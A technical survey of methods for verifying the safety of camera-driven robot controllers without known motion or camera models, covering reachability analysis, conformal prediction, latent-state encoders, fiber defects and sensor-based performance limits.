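# Verifying the safety of image-controlled robots without a model of their motion or their camera

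## What is known and unknown when a robot is steered by images

An image-controlled robot uses one learned controller, usually a neural network, to turn camera images into commands, with no separate step that estimates its position or speed. In a small racing car, for example, the network turns a camera frame into steering and throttle commands, the car moves a little, and the camera delivers the next frame. Engineers train such networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) or by imitation of recorded driving, and they use the same design for drones, robot arms and full-size cars.

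Anyone who runs the car would want to know whether it will still be on the track k frames from now. Control engineering has mature methods for answering such questions, but they start from equations for how the machine moves and what its sensors report. For the racing car, both sets of equations are usually missing. The controller learned directly from images, so nobody had to write them. The sensor equations may be impossible to write anyway, since they would have to give the brightness of every pixel for every position of the car.

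### The closed loop

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, describe such a robot with three formulas, where i counts the frames:

- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i))
- y(i) = o(x(i))
- u(i) = h(y(i))

Here x is the state, the physical quantities that determine what happens next. For the car, these are its position, heading and speed. The image is y and the command is u. The transition model f gives the next state from the present state and command. The observation model o gives the image that a state produces, and h is the controller. Each formula's result is used in the next, and the whole cycle is called the closed loop.

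A safety property φ is a yes-or-no test on the state, with φ(x) = 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. For a simulated racing car, Mao and colleagues count a state as safe when the car is on the track surface. For the Donkey Car, a small physical car with a camera, safe means staying in the right-hand lane of a two-lane track. For the cart pole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, it means a lean of at most 6 degrees. An image can be evidence about safety, but φ is defined only for states. The property to be verified, φ(x(i+k)), concerns the state at a single moment. A car that runs off the track at frame 30 and is back on it by frame 60 therefore passes at k = 60, although it fails the stronger requirement of staying on the track throughout.

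The formula y = o(x) is also a simplification, because the same corner looks different at noon and at dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a second input to the camera model for conditions such as lighting and weather. Mao and colleagues treat this variation as part of the general uncertainty about the future.

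The verifier, the person judging the car's safety, has the controller h and can compute its command for any image, real or invented. The verifier also has logs of images and commands from past runs, with safety labels for some of the logged moments. Mao and colleagues give each window of m consecutive image-command pairs one label, which records whether the robot was safe k steps after the window's last image. The verifier does not have f or o, and does not have x while the car is running. Labels of failures are scarce. Mao and colleagues worked largely with simulators, partly because real-world driving datasets seldom contain many safety violations.

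### How a reachability proof works, and where it stops

Reachability analysis is the standard way to prove a safety property when the models are available. It tracks a whole set of states at once, whereas a simulation tracks a single run. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) defines the reachable set as all states that a system can reach from given starting conditions under the allowed commands and disturbances. Computing this set exactly is intractable for a nonlinear system with a neural network in the loop, so verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The system is proven safe if the larger set contains no unsafe states. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach the unsafe states in that set.

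One step of the proof, for an image-controlled robot, goes like this:

1. Start from a set of states that certainly contains the present one, for instance a box with a lowest and highest value for each quantity.
2. Push the box through o, to get a set that contains every image the camera could produce from those states.
3. Push the images through h, to get the range of commands the controller could issue.
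4. Push the states and commands through f, to get a box that contains every possible next state.
5. Check the new box against φ, and repeat from there until the horizon, the number of steps the proof has to cover.

If the controller reads the state directly, step 2 is not needed. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles this easier case by alternating between bounding the controller's output and propagating the motion.

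*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car braking as it approaches a stopped vehicle, with a time step of 0.1 seconds and a brake command u between 0 and 1. At each time step, the gap shrinks by 0.1 × speed, and the speed falls by 0.1 × (b·u + a) until it reaches zero, where b is the strength of the brake and a is a small constant deceleration. The car starts with a gap between 6 and 8 and a speed between 6 and 6.4. After one time step, the gap lies between 6 − 0.64 = 5.36 and 8 − 0.60 = 7.40. The new speed depends on the command, and so on the images. If, for illustration, steps 2 and 3 gave commands between 0.6 and 0.7, and b = 8 and a = 0.3, the weakest values in their range, the new speed would lie between 5.41 and 5.89. The next time step starts from the box formed by these ranges of gap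 and speed.

The box already contains states that the car cannot reach. A gap of 5.36 arises only if the car started at speed 6.4, and a speed of 5.41 only if it started at 6, so no single car can end up with both. That corner is still in the box, so the next step has to include it. Akinwande and colleagues point out that such errors accumulate over the horizon because each step starts from the previous step's approximation. The excess grows faster when the controller relies on images. Geng and colleagues note that a wide box of states produces a wide range of images, which leads to loose bounds on the controller's commands.

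Without o, the dynamics of the braking car are still two lines of arithmetic, but step 2 cannot be computed. The only set of images certain to contain the right ones is the set of all images, including random noise, and over that set the only known limit on the command is that it lies between 0 and 1. That range allows for a car that never brakes. Starting at speed 6.4, such a car covers about 12 units in twenty steps, but the gap is at most 8, so the proof fails however good the real controller is.

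If f is unknown instead, the proof stops at step 4, because the verifier cannot compute the next box even with the exact command for every state in the current one. Logged runs show where the car went from the states it visited, but a proof must also cover every state in between. That requires some assumption about f, such as a limit on how sharply the motion can change from one state to a neighbouring one.

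### Four degrees of access

Research projects differ a good deal in how much of this information they lack, and a guarantee from one setting does not necessarily hold in another.

Geng and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues know the dynamics and lack only a model of the camera. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, also assume known dynamics and a known controller, and treat sensing and perception as a black box. Their robot is not strictly image-controlled, since a network first estimates the position and a separate controller acts on the estimate, but the verifier has the same information. Mao and colleagues know neither the dynamics nor the camera model, but their simulators report the true position of the racing car and the lean of the pole, which gives them labels without extra work. Nath, Srinivasan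 and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, assume that the planner has neither the state nor even a list of the quantities that make it up, which is natural for a task such as handling rope, where it is unclear what the list would contain.

| Row | Transition model f | Observation model o | States | Where an ordinary reachability proof stops | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | known | known | available | nowhere in principle, though the bounds may be too loose to decide | controllers that read the state directly; hand-built camera geometry |
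| 2 | known | unknown | available | at the images (step 2) | Geng and colleagues; Akinwande and colleagues; Peper and colleagues |
| 3 | unknown | unknown | available for labelling past data, not at run time | at the images and at the motion (steps 2 and 4) | Mao and colleagues, simulated racing car and cart pole |
| 4 | unknown | unknown | unavailable; only images, commands and safety labels | before it starts, for want of a set of states | Nath and colleagues; Mao and colleagues, Donkey Car |

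Some work falls in row 1, but its scope is narrow. Peper and colleagues mention detailed hand-built models of aircraft landing cameras and of the laser scanners on racing cars, but criticize such models for having limited expressiveness and not generalizing to real-world systems. Geng and colleagues say the geometric approach works well in structured settings, such as runway landing and lane keeping, but works poorly elsewhere.

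The border between rows 3 and 4 of the table is not sharp. For their constrained tasks, Nath and colleagues trained a classifier of unsafe images by sampling configurations, labelling them with the simulator's constraint and rendering them as images. The planner never had the state, but whoever prepared the labels did. For the Donkey Car, people labelled over 10,000 images by hand without using the state, which took roughly 5 to 10 hours. However, people can only label what an image shows, such as lane position. They could not label the stress inside an aircraft's structure, an example from Mao and colleagues.

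### Proving, forecasting and enforcing

"Verifying the safety" of the racing car can mean three tasks, which roughly match how *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the field.

The goal of offline verification is to prove, before deployment, that the car stays on the track from every allowed starting position. The proof should also cover runs that nobody has seen yet. Statistical versions require this only for a stated fraction of the runs.

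Online verification forecasts safety during a run, while the car is already moving. The forecaster has the recent images in memory and predicts whether this particular run will stay safe over the next k frames. It can predict that some runs will probably not stay safe, because its purpose is to warn, and it does not change the car's commands.

Enforcing safety means changing the commands, either by planning them with safety as a constraint or by adding a safety filter, which checks each proposed command and replaces it if it predicts that the command will lead to failure. Enforcement is the most useful of the three but also requires the most from its models, which have to predict the effects of commands that the controller would never have issued. It also changes the loop. Once a filter overrides the controller, u = h(y) no longer describes the robot, so a proof or forecast for the original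 loop does not cover the new one. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the controller as fixed and only making predictions.

### Why safety becomes a probability

A sharp still frame does not fix a robot's state, because it does not show speed. Suppose two cars are at the same spot in a bend, pointing the same way, one at walking pace and the other at full speed. The frame is identical for both, and the controller in the formula above receives only that frame, so it sends both cars the same command. The slow car gets round the bend and the fast one slides off. In Geng and colleagues' version of the cart pole, the state has four components: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The camera shows only the position and the angle.

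Earlier frames help, since two frames a known time apart reveal how far the car moved between them. The logged commands help as well. Mao and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle has not changed by mid-turn, which may be less likely to make the turn. Even so, a window of m images does not in general determine the state. They therefore treat the present state as a draw from a belief distribution, the spread of states that could lie behind the recent images. Each of those states has its own future, some safe and some not, so future safety becomes a yes-or-no event with a probability:

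P( φ(x(i+k)) = 1 | y(i−m+1), …, y(i) )

Much of the uncertainty in this expression comes from what the observer doesn't know, as the car itself may be deterministic. The probability therefore depends on the population of runs as well as on the images. If 10 in 100 cars that produce these frames are going too fast, the car is safe with probability 0.9. If retuning the throttle raises that to 30 in 100, the probability falls to 0.7 for the same frames. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is applied to, and inspecting an individual image would not reveal it.

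### Encoders and world models

Most of the work in rows 3 and 4 compresses images before forecasting from them. An encoder, which is a learned function, turns an image or a few images into a short vector called the latent state. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the encoder reduces an image of 4,096 pixels to 32 numbers. They train it together with a decoder that rebuilds the image from those numbers, so the vector must contain the information needed to redraw the scene.

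A world model learns to predict future images or latent states from past ones and from commands. Nath and colleagues build theirs without reconstructing images. They encode each frame as a vector z, append the differences between successive vectors, and train a network to predict the next combined state from the current one and the command. The differences stand in for speed, which a latent state encoded from a single frame would lack. To predict many steps ahead, the model uses each prediction as the next input, so small errors can compound.

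A world model of this kind replaces f and o together and uses learned coordinates, which usually have no physical meaning. As Akinwande and colleagues observe, this makes it unclear which real conditions a guarantee over a set of latent values covers. The safety property is also undefined in these coordinates, because φ is a test on x. A second learned function has to sort latent states into safe and unsafe, and only the labels connect it to the physical world.

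Geng and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues use "world model" differently, to mean a model that generates the image corresponding to a physical state, while ordinary equations still describe the motion. These models replace only o, so "learned camera models" describes them better.

### Calibration

A neural network's output between 0 and 1 has to be compared with actual outcomes before it can be read as a probability. The network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the moments to which it assigns an 80% chance of safety, about 80% should turn out safe. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and commonly overconfident, but a correction fitted afterwards on separate data can remove much of the error.

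Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error. The verifier sorts forecasts into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed share of safe outcomes, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. Suppose one bin holds 200 forecasts that average 0.90, and 170 of those cases turn out safe. The observed share is 0.85, so the gap is 0.05. A second bin holds 100 forecasts that average 0.40, and 50 of those cases turn out safe, so the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error is (200 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.10) / 300, or about 0.067.

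A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If 70% of all moments are followed by a safe outcome, a forecaster that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish safe moments from dangerous ones. Mao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe). The constant forecaster scores 0.21, while one that is always certain and correct scores 0.

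### Conformal prediction

The verifier measures the calibration just described. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, whatever the predictor. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the textbook account, and the common version of the method takes only a few lines.

Suppose a network predicts where a racing car will be 20 frames from now. The verifier sets aside 99 cases that were not used in training, records the prediction error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate δ and K held-out cases, the bound is the error at rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With K = 99 and δ = 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 18 centimetres, the next prediction has at least a 95% probability of being within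 18 centimetres of the car's true position. If the network predicts that the car will be 30 centimetres inside the edge of the track, the car will be on the track with at least that probability, provided the verifier chose this prediction in advance and not for its wide margin.

This follows from a counting argument. The new case brings the number of errors to 100. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank, it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the 95th smallest of the other 99. The argument does not depend on how the predictor works. A bad predictor makes large errors, so it gets a wide bound, which is valid but possibly useless.

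The rule also requires a minimum number of held-out cases, K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the miss rate. A 5% miss rate needs at least 19 cases, and with fewer the method returns an infinite bound. A 1% miss rate needs at least 99, and a rate of one in a million, which is closer to what people want from a machine that can kill someone, needs at least 999,999.

The bound depends on the new case being "as likely to hold any one rank as any other". This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the held-out cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. Successive frames of one run generally do not, because each frame depends on the one before, so Mao and colleagues describe their calibration examples as coming from independent trajectories. Held-out cases from sunny afternoons are not exchangeable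 with a new case at dusk. Planning makes exchangeability harder to justify, because a planner that uses the bound to choose commands also influences which situations the robot gets into. Nath and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes exchangeability between the errors met during control and those in the calibration data. They collect data from varied starting points and goals, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not establish it.

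Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the coverage that a particular set achieves. For 99 cases and a 5% miss rate, this coverage averages 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so an unlucky set may give a bound that covers only 91% of new cases. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

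The guarantee is also an average over situations, and more calibration data does not change that. Suppose nine tenths of the car's frames come from straights and one tenth from bends. A bound that holds in every straight but in only half of the bends is correct 0.9 + 0.05 = 95% of the time, as promised, even though bends are where cars leave the track. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over test cases. Users would often like a guarantee for the individual case in front of them, but exact guarantees of that kind are impossible without assumptions about the underlying distribution. A verifier who suspects that a bound fails in bends can calibrate them separately, but each group then needs its own held-out cases, at least 19 for a 5% miss rate, and someone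 must identify the group beforehand.

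## What theory says images can and cannot reveal about safety

Calibration and conformal prediction can correct a forecaster's numbers, but they cannot supply information that the forecaster's input lacks. Suppose a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same image. The controller then issues the same command in both, so any function of the image and the command returns the same answer for both. If that answer is "safe" or "unsafe", it is wrong for one of them, even if it comes from a larger network or a person looking at the image.

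One matching frame usually does little harm, because later frames differ. The slow car and the fast car in the bend look alike for an instant, but a tenth of a second later they are in different places. The problem is more serious when two starting states are indistinguishable, meaning that the runs from them produce the same images, and therefore the same commands, at every later time. Whether two states are indistinguishable depends on the controller as well as the camera. For example, a dry road and an icy road may look the same as long as the car rolls straight ahead at constant speed. Braking would produce images that differ between the two roads, but a controller that never brakes there never receives those images.

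### Missing from the image, or dropped by the encoder

Most forecasters and safety filters in this field take a latent state as input rather than the image itself. The observation model o maps the true state x to an image, and the encoder E maps that image to the latent state z = E(o(x)). Information about safety can be lost at either stage. If two states give the same image, they give the same latent state under every possible encoder, and only another sensor can distinguish them. Images don't show, for example, the stress inside an aircraft's structure or the temperature of a closed pot. If the images differ but the encoder maps them to the same latent state, a different encoder could preserve the difference.

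Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, state this distinction as a short proposition and show the second kind of loss in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, with one extra block placed at random. The encoder receives camera images that show the block, plus the ball's position and velocity, which carry no information about the block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same proposed push dangerous in one and harmless in the other. A safety filter built on the world model's latent state refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it never distinguished the two scenes, although the block was visible each time. A filter using a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels,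 made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs. The paper also defines an overlap measure, which counts the safe actions that a filter must refuse along with the unsafe ones.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason a common training recipe could produce an encoder that drops an obstacle. The recipe trains the encoder to produce latent states whose next value is easy to predict, and adds a term that keeps these states spread out so that the encoder can't map every image to one constant. The paper constructs linear systems in which this objective reaches its minimum even though the encoder has discarded every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a pattern of motion that grows unless feedback corrects it, such as the lean of a balanced pole.

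The construction splits the state into a part that settles by itself and a part that grows, where the settling part does not depend on the growing part. An encoder that keeps only the settling part still allows perfect prediction, and its latent states can be as spread out as the objective requires, so the objective does not penalize it for dropping the growing part.

As a remedy, Toso and colleagues add a second training task: reconstructing the commands issued between two moments from the latent states at those moments. They prove that, for linear systems and sufficiently varied commands, an encoder that allows exact reconstruction must preserve every direction in which commands can move the state within that time. The world model in the maze was trained on this task but still lost the block. The proof presumably doesn't cover the block, because no command moves it.

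### A hidden quantity that grows

How badly can a latent state mislead a safety check? Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, answer this with a system of two variables:

- dx1/dt = u + c·x2
- dx2/dt = b·x1 − a·x2

The encoder keeps x1 and discards x2, so z = x1. The analysis depends on how far a state is from failure, which the yes-or-no property φ does not measure. Let s(x) be a safety score that is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Here s = 1 − x1 − x2.

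If c = 0, x2 has no effect on x1, and if a = −0.5, x2 grows. With these values, if x1 starts at 0, x2 starts at 0.1 and the command stays at 0, then x1 stays at 0 while x2 = 0.1·e^(0.5t). The score reaches zero when e^(0.5t) = 10, at t = 2·ln 10, or about 4.6 time units.

| Time | Latent state z | Error of the latent model | Hidden x2 | Safety score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
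| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 | −1.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 14.84 | −13.84 |

A battery cell in thermal runaway behaves a little like x2. The cell's heat speeds up the reaction that produces more heat, while the camera shows a robot standing still.

The model error is zero because the latent model only has to predict x1, which changes at exactly the rate u. A runtime check that compares predicted and actual latent states would therefore show perfect agreement throughout the failing run. If x2 starts at 0 instead of 0.1, the score stays at 1 forever, but the latent states and commands are the same as in the failing run. Any monitor that uses only the history of z and u, however long, therefore gives the same output for both runs.

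A forecast can still be calibrated here, but it gives every run the same probability, like the forecaster that always outputs 0.7, so it cannot identify which runs will fail.

Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function of z that never exceeds the true safety score of any reachable state with that latent state. For this system no certificate exists. At z = 0 the function would have to lie below every number in the last column of the table, and that column falls without limit. The proof relies on three properties of the discarded variable:

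- It is unobservable, meaning that it never affects the latent state.
- It is unstable, so it grows without any outside push.
- Safety is unbounded below as it grows.

If x2 affects x1 even slightly (c ≠ 0), an observer can recover x2 as (dz/dt − u)/c. The recovery may still be poor in practice. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate of change of z becomes an error of 0.1 in x2, which is as large as the starting value in the example. It is an open question how much time and precision the recovery needs as c approaches zero.

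Dropping the third property also makes a certificate possible again. Mootz and colleagues replace x2 in the safety score with tanh(x2), which levels off at 1. With a weight of 0.5, the score is s = 1 − x1 − 0.5·tanh(x2), which is always at least 0.5 − x1. A controller that keeps x1 at or below 0.5 is therefore safe whatever the value of x2, even though x2 is still hidden and growing. But the controller also has to avoid states with x1 between 0.5 and 1, many of which are safe.

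No quantity in a real machine grows forever, so strictly speaking the third property holds only in a model. But even when a certificate exists, it can still be useless. With a weight of 2 instead of 0.5, the certificate would be −1 − z, and the controller would have to keep x1 at or below −1, which is no use for a robot that works around x1 = 0.

### The fiber defect

Whether a certificate is useful depends on how much safety varies among states with the same latent state. The fiber over z is the set of all states that the encoder maps to z. In the two-variable system, each fiber is a line on which x1 is fixed and x2 takes any value. Mootz and colleagues pick one reference state on each fiber and define the fiber defect as

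D(z) = the largest value of s(reference state) − s(x), over all reachable states x on the fiber.

It is the most that true safety can fall below the reference value while the latent state stays the same.

When a = 0.5, the hidden variable x2 decays. If x1 = 0 and x2 starts anywhere between 0 and 0.1, x2 shrinks towards 0 and stays in that range. With a reference state of x2 = 0, the defect at z = 0 is 0.1. The latent safety score, 1 − z, is then 1, and true safety is at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The encoder still discards x2, but this lowers the safety guarantee by only 0.1. In the growing case, the same calculation gives an infinite defect.

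Decay keeps the defect finite but not necessarily small, since something else may keep pushing the hidden variable up. In another example from Mootz and colleagues, x1 stays at 0.5 and drives x2 towards 0.5/a, where a is the rate of decay. The safety score is 1 − x1 − 0.5·x2, and x2 starts between −0.5 and 0.8. At a = 0.8, x2 never exceeds 0.8 and the true safety score never falls below 0.1. At a = 0.5, x2 can approach 1 and the worst true score falls to zero. At a = 0.25, the worst true score falls towards −0.5. In all three cases, the latent state is identical and the latent score, 1 − z, stays at 0.5.

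### The margin for model error

The latent models so far were exact. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed how an inexact model affects such guarantees, and the later result builds on their work. They measure the model's error by γ, the largest difference between the latent state's actual motion and the model's prediction over all states in a region.

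Their argument uses a barrier function β(z), a score on latent states that the controller keeps from falling too fast. According to the latent model, it must satisfy dβ/dt ≥ −α·β for some positive rate α. The closer β is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses zero. If the model is wrong by up to γ, and β changes by at most L for each unit of change in z, the true rate can be lower by L·γ:

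dβ/dt ≥ −α·β − L·γ

The right-hand side is zero at β = −Lγ/α, so β cannot fall below that value. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 2, the barrier's lower limit is −0.05.

This implies something about the real system only if every latent state with β of at least −0.05 belongs to what Lutkus and colleagues call the latent safe set, which contains only latent states that no unsafe state maps to. They note in passing that an encoder may map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state, which is then excluded from the set. In the system with the growing x2, every latent state has some unsafe state mapped to it, so the latent safe set is empty and their theorem, though still true, has nothing to apply to.

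Mootz and colleagues make the cost of the lost information explicit. Suppose that the barrier never exceeds true safety at the reference state of any fiber, and that D̄ is the largest fiber defect. Then a run that starts with β of at least −Lγ/α satisfies, at all times,

s(x) ≥ β(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

With the numbers above, the two margins are 0.05 and 0.1, so true safety never falls below −0.15, which still allows failure. To guarantee safety, the designer subtracts 0.15 from the barrier and rechecks the barrier condition, which the lowered function may not satisfy.

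A better latent model reduces γ but does not change D̄. Both are hard to measure because they are worst cases over physical states. Lutkus and colleagues train their encoders on errors averaged over a dataset, and this average can be small even when the worst case is large. Their encoders also take the physical state as input, not an image.

### Detectability in plain words

In control theory, a system is detectable through a given sensor if every part of its motion that the sensor cannot reveal dies out by itself. The decaying example meets this condition, unlike the growing one. Detectability is weaker than observability, which requires that the whole starting state be recoverable from a finite series of measurements. A detectable system's sensor can miss a vibration that fades within a second, but it must reveal the lean of a balanced pole, which grows unless corrected. Toso and colleagues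 prove that, for linear systems, a controller that uses only latent states can stabilize the robot if and only if the robot is detectable through the encoder.

Images can be enough to verify safety even when they hide part of the motion that never dies out. For example, a camera may show where a car is in its lane but not how far along the road it is. The error in an estimate of that distance may never die out, but it doesn't affect whether the car is in its lane. Mootz and colleagues therefore define safety-detectability, which requires only that the safety score not depend on any hidden part of the motion that fails to die out. For linear systems, if safety is detectable through the encoder, the fiber defect is finite and every suitable barrier carries over with a finite margin; otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The proof assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded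 and that no hidden mode is exactly on the border between growth and decay.

Replacing the controller does not fix a linear system that fails this test. Two states with the same latent history receive the same commands, so the commands cancel out of the difference between the states, and that difference grows as it would with no controller. The fix has to be in the encoder or the sensor. Engineers can run the test before they train a controller, with a short calculation on the matrices that describe the motion and the encoder, but those matrices are a model of f and o.

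### A test on cart-pole encoders

Mootz and colleagues also estimated the two margins for a simulated cart pole on a track extending 2 metres to either side of the centre. Safety depends only on the cart's position. They began with a hand-made encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular speed and drops everything about the cart. In two runs with identical latent histories, the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

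They then trained two groups of 30 encoders that each compress the four state variables to two. Both groups learned to predict their own latent states and to reproduce an expert's commands. One group also had to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent state, which Mootz and colleagues call a safety readout. The usable-bound row below counts the encoders for which the barrier's highest value exceeded the sum of the two margins, so the bound would imply safety on some part of the track.

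| Measure | Plain encoders | Encoders with safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error, Lγ/α | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The barrier can never exceed 1, and for a typical plain encoder the two margins add up to about 1.0, which leaves no room below that limit. Model error, which engineers usually monitor, was on average slightly higher for the encoders that kept the safety information, so choosing an encoder by this error would, if anything, have favoured those that did not keep it.

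The cart stayed on the track in 59 of the 60 cases, including all 29 behind the "0 of 29" figure. In those 29, the attempt to bound the cart's safety from the latent state failed. With the remaining plain encoder, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26. The count for the safety-readout group also depends on the chosen rate α. It was 3 of 30 at α = 1 and all 30 at α = 8, while the plain group stayed at zero throughout. All of these margins are estimated from sampled states, so they do not certify safety. Both in training and in use, the encoders received true physical states, which an image-controlled robot does not have. I expect the contrast between the groups to carry over to images, but nobody has shown it in this form.

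### Limits set by the sensor

The work discussed so far concerns particular encoders and certificates. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) instead derive an upper bound on how well any controller can perform with a given sensor, regardless of the control policy's size or how engineers produced it. They mention the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone as a motivation, but do not try to settle it.

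For a single decision that succeeds or fails, the ceiling depends on two numbers. One is q, the best success rate without looking at the sensor at all. The other is I, the information in bits that a sensor reading carries about the state. The success rate p of any policy must satisfy

p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and only one side is open, with both sides equally likely. Without a sensor it succeeds half the time, so q = 0.5. The largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.68 if the sensor carries a tenth of a bit, and 1 if it carries a full bit. For tasks with several decisions, Majumdar and colleagues apply a similar bound backwards from the last step.

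The role of q explains why a poor sensor is sometimes good enough. In one example, a robot in a short corridor must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the fixed sequence "left, right, right" works from every starting position. This sequence earns an expected reward of 3.425, just below the computed ceiling of 3.5 for a sensor that returns random positions. Catching a falling ball depends more on the sensor because the robot cannot predict which way the ball will drift. In that example, a controller with a noiseless sensor scored above the ceiling for a noisy one.

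Majumdar and colleagues' most practical example is a robot that has to steer between six randomly placed obstacles using a depth sensor, which measures distance along a number of rays. They computed, with 95% confidence, that no policy using 5 rays can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network using 50 rays achieved about 86%, so better training could never bring the 5-ray robot up to that level. Such a limit cannot show that a robot is safe, however, because a controller may succeed only 60% of the time even with a sensor that permits 99%.

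*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) identifies a weakness in this method, which computes the sensor's information for a robot that moves without feedback. Such a robot may drift far, so its sensor readings vary a lot and seem to carry a lot of information. A good controller keeps the robot near its target, where the readings vary less and carry less information. The older bound therefore overestimates the sensor's information, especially when feedback works well.

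Their own bound is a lower limit on cost, where a higher cost means worse performance. The derivation starts with a guess at the cost. A controller that achieves this cost must keep the state close to its target, which caps the information from the sensor, and this cap implies a minimum cost. If the minimum is higher than the guess, no controller can achieve the guess. The bound is the value at which the guess equals the minimum.

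Pacelli and Theodorou first tested their bound on an LQG problem, which has linear motion, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, and for which the optimal cost is known exactly. The bound reached over half of the optimal cost at a sensor noise of about 2 and over 80% at about 10. Both noise levels are very high for this system. Without control, its state would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.32, and a noise of 2 is about six times that variation.

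The other example is a Dubins car, a simplified car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It follows a figure of eight, and its sensor reports a noisy position but no heading. At a low noise level of 0.1, the bound was about 10% of the cost of a standard controller. The version based on uncontrolled motion gave a negative bound, which is uninformative because the cost cannot be negative. The 10% bound is better, but the standard controller could still be anywhere from close to optimal to about ten times the lowest possible cost. The theory is still weak for good sensors, the case that matters most for a working robot.

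### What the limits require, and what they are good for

Computing any of these quantities requires information that the verifier of an image-controlled robot lacks. Majumdar and colleagues can do without equations of motion if a simulator supplies sampled states, but they need to compute the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Standard formulas exist for a depth sensor with 5 rays, but a camera would require an observation model that assigns a probability to every possible image. Pacelli and Theodorou need the equations of motion and a sensor function with Gaussian noise. Computing the fiber defect requires the true safety score of every reachable state.

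An engineer can still compute a valid ceiling on the success rate with a crude substitute for the camera, because assuming more information never lowers the ceiling. For instance, the engineer could assume that the camera reports the exact position of every visible object, which is more than a real camera delivers. If a robot with this idealized sensor cannot reach the required success rate, a robot with the real camera cannot either, provided that the simulated task matches the real one. If it can, the engineer still doesn't know whether the real camera is good enough.

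The fiber defect is also useful in a simulator, where true states are available. A large estimated defect means the encoder is losing information that matters for safety, and the designer can identify that information by examining the pairs of states that produce the defect. The designer can then add labels for the missing quantity and retrain the encoder. A separate test is needed to determine whether the improvement carries over to real images.

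Engineers can apply the impossibility result without any computation. If a quantity is invisible to the camera, grows when nothing corrects it, and can make the robot fail, then no monitor that uses only the images can tell the failing runs from the others. A robot whose battery can overheat, for example, needs a thermometer.

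## Proofs that use a learned model of the camera

Even when the camera shows everything that matters for safety, an ordinary reachability proof stops at step 2, because nobody can write down the function o that turns a state into an image. One family of methods trains a neural network, the generator g, to approximate o using images paired with the states in which the camera took them. The generator takes a state x, usually with a few extra numbers z, and outputs an image like the ones the camera produces in that state. Feeding this image into the controller h gives a combined network h(g(x, z)) that turns a few numbers into a command, so existing tools for controllers that read the state directly can verify it.

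The numbers z stand for whatever changes the image without changing the state, such as lighting or marks on the road. The verifier lets them vary over a fixed range and requires safety for every value.

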